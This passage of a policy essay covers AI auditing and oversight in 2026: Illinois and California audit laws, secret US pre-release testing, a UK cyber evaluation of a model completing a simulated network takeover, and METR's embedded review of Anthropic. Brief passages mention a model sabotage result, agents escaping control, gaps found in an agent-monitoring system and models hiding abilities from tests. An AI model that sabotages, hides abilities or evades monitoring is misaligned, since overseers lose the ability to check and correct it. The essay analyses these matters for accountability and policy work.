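An auditor who can read a developer's unredacted files could leak them, or become a target for spies. Illinois lets developers require review on their own premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality rules. These precautions are reasonable, but strict limits on notes could make it hard for the auditor to record her reasons or for others to check her work later.

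Brundage and colleagues borrow several methods from other fields for protecting secrets during an audit. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study a rival's secrets because its members take no part in decisions where the information would give them an advantage. Developers could also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a trial of software that lets evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but the trial used only small models that were not in commercial use. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit who sees model weights, but a weaker reason to refuse an audit of decisions and test logs.

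Secrecy can also limit what the state learns. Illinois officials can obtain the audit report on request, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer using a report from which that developer had removed some details. However, the act exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

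### California's voluntary system

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for organizations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Virginia lawmakers considered a similar bill in 2026, HB 797, on independent verification organizations.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
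| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who approves auditors | The developer, within the act's rules | The state registers auditors and gives some a special designation |
| Key dates | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Criteria for the designation by January 1, 2028; registry by January 1, 2029 |

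Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of a model in operation, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending an organization or ending its designation, for example after a serious lapse in cybersecurity.

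These criteria come closer to evaluating the model itself than the Illinois act does. But SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Each organization must report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any model. Companies could already seek independent testing, as CIO Dive points out, so the main change is that the state will vouch for some of the testers.

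An earlier draft, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organizations certify models. In a lawsuit over harm, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The legislature dropped both ideas. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

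Dropping the presumption was probably wise while the field is so young. Developers could have sought the certificate that was easiest to get, then used it as a defense against claims by people their models had harmed. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But with neither the presumption nor a mandate, California gives developers less reason to invite a demanding auditor.

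AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California must register first, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An early version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest mentions only a general ban on relationships likely to impair independence and a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

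California's registry may still affect Illinois audits. Most large developers will probably use much the same framework in both states, so an auditor who checks it for Illinois may also be assessing controls that California law requires, and might then have to register in California. But Illinois audits can begin a year before the registry has to open, so the first auditors may start work without any state having vetted them.

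Governments could also give developers a commercial reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits before public agencies buy AI for sensitive uses such as health care and defense. A buyer can ask for more than a statute requires, including an AAL-2 audit in which the auditor reruns the developer's tests. A purchasing requirement would put little pressure on a developer that does not sell to governments, or on one that keeps its most capable models for its own researchers.

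## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

An Illinois auditor will read a developer's documents but may never examine its model. US federal officials, by contrast, can test some models before release, but the public learns almost nothing about the tests. President Trump set up this testing with an executive order in June 2026. Before the testing framework was ready, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

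### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could comply by giving officials access for only two days.

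An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony in May after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both versions rule out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that testing could miss risky models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking might not be covered. The review also takes place before a planned release, which leaves out models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI had no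 plan to release.

The federal government already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency. CAISI published some reports anyway. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, says officials then told CAISI to pause the reports while agencies implemented the order.

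The NSA is a sensible choice to judge hacking ability because it employs many professional hackers. But as an intelligence agency, it has little tradition of publishing its findings. While CAISI's reports are paused, the public may have to rely on developers to disclose the results of federal tests. OpenAI mentioned one of CAISI's findings in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but a developer could omit an unfavorable one.

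### Two Anthropic models disappear for 19 days

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners can amount to a ban on everyone. The models returned on July 1.

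The legal basis was doubtful. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly, because the outputs a foreigner might obtain do not exist yet. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

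Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so the dispute was mainly about how officials should decide. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of its models, so some observers suspected a political motive. The Center for American Progress' highly critical article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A published threshold and test result would have helped to show whether the action was legitimate or politically motivated.

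### Whether this is licensing

The government turned next to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview the next day. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

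In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His reasoning, set out in his Center for American Progress article, is that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Developers may refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. He argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one.

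His organization is on the left, but critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed the order and considered the prediction correct by June 26. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to delay a company's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over what a model may say.

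There is a reasonable case against calling the system licensing. The order expressly disclaims licensing, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under separate powers. Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute would quickly fail in court. But someone would have to sue first, and a developer that has agreed to wait two weeks for approval has little to challenge and may not want to antagonize the officials who will review its next model. The evidence for "licensing in practice" is therefore fairly strong for June and July. It is harder to judge how the system has worked since August, because the administration has not published the framework.

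### The unpublished framework

The White House briefed selected companies on the finished framework on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Some details leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing close to release makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but leaves developers less time to fix any problems.

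On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). The group, which also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, sued on September 1 (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

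The government's October 30 letter, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), gives a few details about the withheld records. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI labs, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. The government cited a draft executive order from May, also withheld, as the legal authority. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

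### What secrecy protects

The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for some of the material. If the list of trusted partners were published, foreign spies who wanted an unreleased model with strong hacking skills would know which companies to break into. The government also says it derived the list from confidential customer lists, which competitors would like to see.

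Keeping test questions secret also prevents developers from training a model on them. The Next Web points out that published criteria would show sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they overlook.

These reasons are much weaker for the program's rules. A critic quoted in Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) accepted that officials might have to classify the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." An attacker gains little from learning how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Secrecy may even reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that firms left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

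The seven pages may well contain sensitive passages, for example on how to store models securely. Officials could black those out and publish the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that no part could reasonably be separated and released.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models before release and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It has no instrument like the June 12 order for stopping a launch, but it publishes some of its results in enough detail for outsiders to argue about them.

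In April 2026, for instance, the institute published a cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. The main test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could take over a well-defended one.

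The institute published enough detail for readers to question the result, which they could not have done if it had written only that Mythos Preview posed "an elevated cyber risk". Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, so the test showed that the model could do the task but not how reliably. A security expert could object that real companies have people watching for intruders, or that a real attacker could try far more than ten times.

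Other British results have been published only in developers' cards. One is the Mythos 5 sabotage result, which Simula's reviewers thought Anthropic had obscured with a reassuring headline. So although the institute tests independently, developers sometimes decide how its results are presented to the public.

### What a release can tell outsiders

Suppose one new model in ten would give attackers dangerous help. The government tests every model, blocks those that fail, and never fails a safe one. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, the chance that a released model is dangerous is

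(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. If the test catches only 20% of them, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082,

or about 8%, hardly better than the 10% before testing. Someone who knows only that the government tested the model and its developer released it cannot tell these cases apart.

A model's launch is hard for an outsider to interpret. The developer might never have submitted the model for testing, or officials might have found a serious problem and let the launch go ahead because they had no legal way to stop it or thought the benefits to defenders outweighed the danger. A delay is just as hard to interpret, since officials might be worried about hacking or short of staff.

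Outsiders would not need the test questions to do better. The table lists some possible disclosures, from the least sensitive to the most.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could judge | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks officials tested | Whether anyone looked at biology or loss of control | Low |
| Model version, type of access and length of testing | Whether testers could have brought out hidden abilities | Low |
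| Result against a stated threshold, and what officials decided | Whether the model passed, or went on sale despite failing | Moderate, especially before fixes are in place |
| Test questions and successful attacks | Whether the test was well made | High |

The first two rows alone would show whether a test was thorough enough to be useful. Officials could publish the third after the developer had fixed any problems, and show the fourth to reviewers with security clearances, such as staff of the congressional intelligence committees. The British report on Mythos Preview covers much of the first three rows, and its publication suggests that a government can disclose this much about a dangerous capability without giving attackers instructions.

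The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also examining what developers say in public. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission could use these records to check whether an advertised safeguard was actually running, without testing a model. But it is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it would have much less to pursue if a company had honestly reported a weak test.

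## Outside reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have also voluntarily let outside reviewers in. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On November 5 it published its findings and a review of what Anthropic had said publicly on the subject in August. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's own account with what METR concluded from the company's internal records.

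### What Anthropic wrote in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. The report covers February to July and has 186 pages, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in the report that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the new information because Anthropic did not have to disclose it, though he found some of it alarming.

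One section covers "automated R&D", the risk that AI speeds up AI development so much that safety work can't keep pace. Anthropic rated this risk as low, but with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

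That number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

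METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

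Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A year's worth of progress would take about 6.09 months at that pace, only about three days longer than at exactly twice the old pace. METR thought "roughly two" would have been the more informative description.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company's central estimate was below two. It would probably fall within the exception in California's SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was to the threshold, or how unsure it was about whether it had crossed it.

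METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still low.

### How the published claims helped the reviewers

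METR had been checking this part of Anthropic's reporting since the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that only 16 people answered. METR thought such a small survey, with such coarse questions, provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

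METR could make these objections because Anthropic had published an argument with identifiable steps. If the company had written only that its experts considered the risk low, METR would have had no survey to criticize. In August, the reviewers could compare Anthropic's stated factor of two with the company's private estimate and data.

Published figures alone would not have been enough to find the actual speed-up in AI development. In July, METR (2026) published a researcher's attempt to infer it from one public number, an eightfold rise in code output. The researcher had to guess how much of the extra code was useful, because some of it might be wordier than human code and some might be low-stakes work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires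 direct evidence from inside companies.

### How METR estimated the pace

The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

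The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

Readers can follow the part of the analysis that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

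| Basis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It said the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

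Adding recent internal models noticeably changed METR's estimate, which had been about 1.7 without them, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public models alone could also have been explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models made that explanation less likely. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which nobody outside the company could have known.

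METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the increase, and METR's team was not unanimous about the overall pace.

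### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The result is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because better models also depend on computing power.

Suppose growth in computing power accounted for a third of the old pace and research ideas for the other two thirds. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, the contribution from ideas must rise from two thirds to five thirds to double the total. Ideas would therefore have to come 2.5 times as fast.

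But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power is fixed, the rate of new ideas then grows with the square root of labor, so getting ideas 2.5 times as fast would take 2.5^2, or about 6, times as much labor. Cotra raises this to very roughly 10 times as much, to allow for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find.

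The researcher who wrote METR's July note had guessed that a labor speed-up of about 3.5 would be enough to double the pace of research and development. The two figures partly measure different things, since Cotra's is for doubling overall capability progress while computing power grows at its old rate. Still, an outsider who knew only the staff's answer of 12 could reach quite different conclusions about the company's pace, depending on which model they used to interpret it. A law requiring developers to publish productivity surveys would not remove this difficulty.

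### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, it wrote in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment the same week, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

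On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended version of the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could say the threshold was met without accepting that its August report had been wrong.

Data alone cannot settle whether current models had also met the threshold, because the answer depends partly on what Anthropic's policy means, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had improved faster than usual for part of that period, the same recent progress could be less than double the policy's baseline. The policy also requires AI to be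 a plausible cause. If progress doubled and AI produced 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

The sequence doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind. The company had already written that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had nearly three more months of data than in August. But METR had made it harder for Anthropic to repeat the August wording without explaining the uncertainty behind it.

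### What the redactions kept from readers

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals speed up.

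METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to regulate, and readers have to take it largely on trust.

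The redactions also make METR's main estimate hard to judge. The published benchmark analysis is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR settled on about a doubling, partly because of evidence the public cannot see. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

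His argument has some force because evidence about why a company is progressing quickly often reveals how to do the same. Redactions caused less trouble in METR's earlier reviews of other risks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined five redactions and mostly accepted them. METR also ran a pilot assessment of how AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Its report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no redactions that were important to its conclusions apart from those it noted.

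Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to share. On December 4, Anthropic published a chart of its pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that labs rarely share such data. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own chart a month earlier and proposed using the measure to help pace development. These disclosures raise the question of how much of the material removed from METR's report a company could release if its competitors did the same.

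Government officials could see the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full report. In the EU, the AI Office might be able to demand the data under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed the data to check whether Anthropic had assessed its risks properly. Officials could then judge whether METR's conclusion follows from the hidden evidence, which would be more useful to the public than a second company-approved summary.

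### The terms of access

While METR was working on this assessment, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It has therefore given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

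OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
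| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organization publishes independently |
| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic cannot silence the evaluators. This is better than letting a company decide whether a report appears at all. But METR's November assessment shows how much a company can remove without a veto, since the assessment kept its conclusion but lost most of the best evidence for it.

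Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture. At OpenAI, the agreed scope of each review matters more than the number of reviewers. Four organizations might each do excellent work on their own topic without anyone examining, for example, who can overrule an alert during a hacking test. Delayed publication can also matter if a company releases a new model before the public learns what was wrong with the old one.

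These arrangements can still uncover problems that no system card would reveal. In October, METR published a test in which outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents.

### What an invited reviewer can establish

Anthropic has compared its METR reviewers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses relationships that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. Some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff.

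METR's published work provides some evidence of its independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR's assessment appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding of rapid progress is weak evidence of independence because it might have pleased some investors while worrying regulators. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence, because a company about to go public is unlikely to want an outsider to call its risk reporting too reassuring. But one critical report cannot show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

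The reviewers also depend on their host's records. METR could recalculate an acceleration from the scores it received, but it could not be sure it had scores for every internal model. Leaving out the best model would have lowered the estimate. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and interviews with 15 people would have made it risky. To rule it out, METR would have needed independent records of how the company used its computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect such records only at their third level of assurance and above.

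METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low has a similar limit. It is a second opinion based on far more than the public could see, but METR did not test the unreleased models during this assessment. If one of them had been hiding an ability, its benchmark scores would probably not have revealed it. The six embedded staff can use Anthropic's internal tools, so they may be better able to notice this. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

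METR made the comparison that embarrassed Anthropic by reading the public and private versions of one report side by side, which required no model and little computing power. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to the unredacted version of anything a large developer publishes under the state's act, so they could make the same comparison at a company that had never invited outside reviewers.
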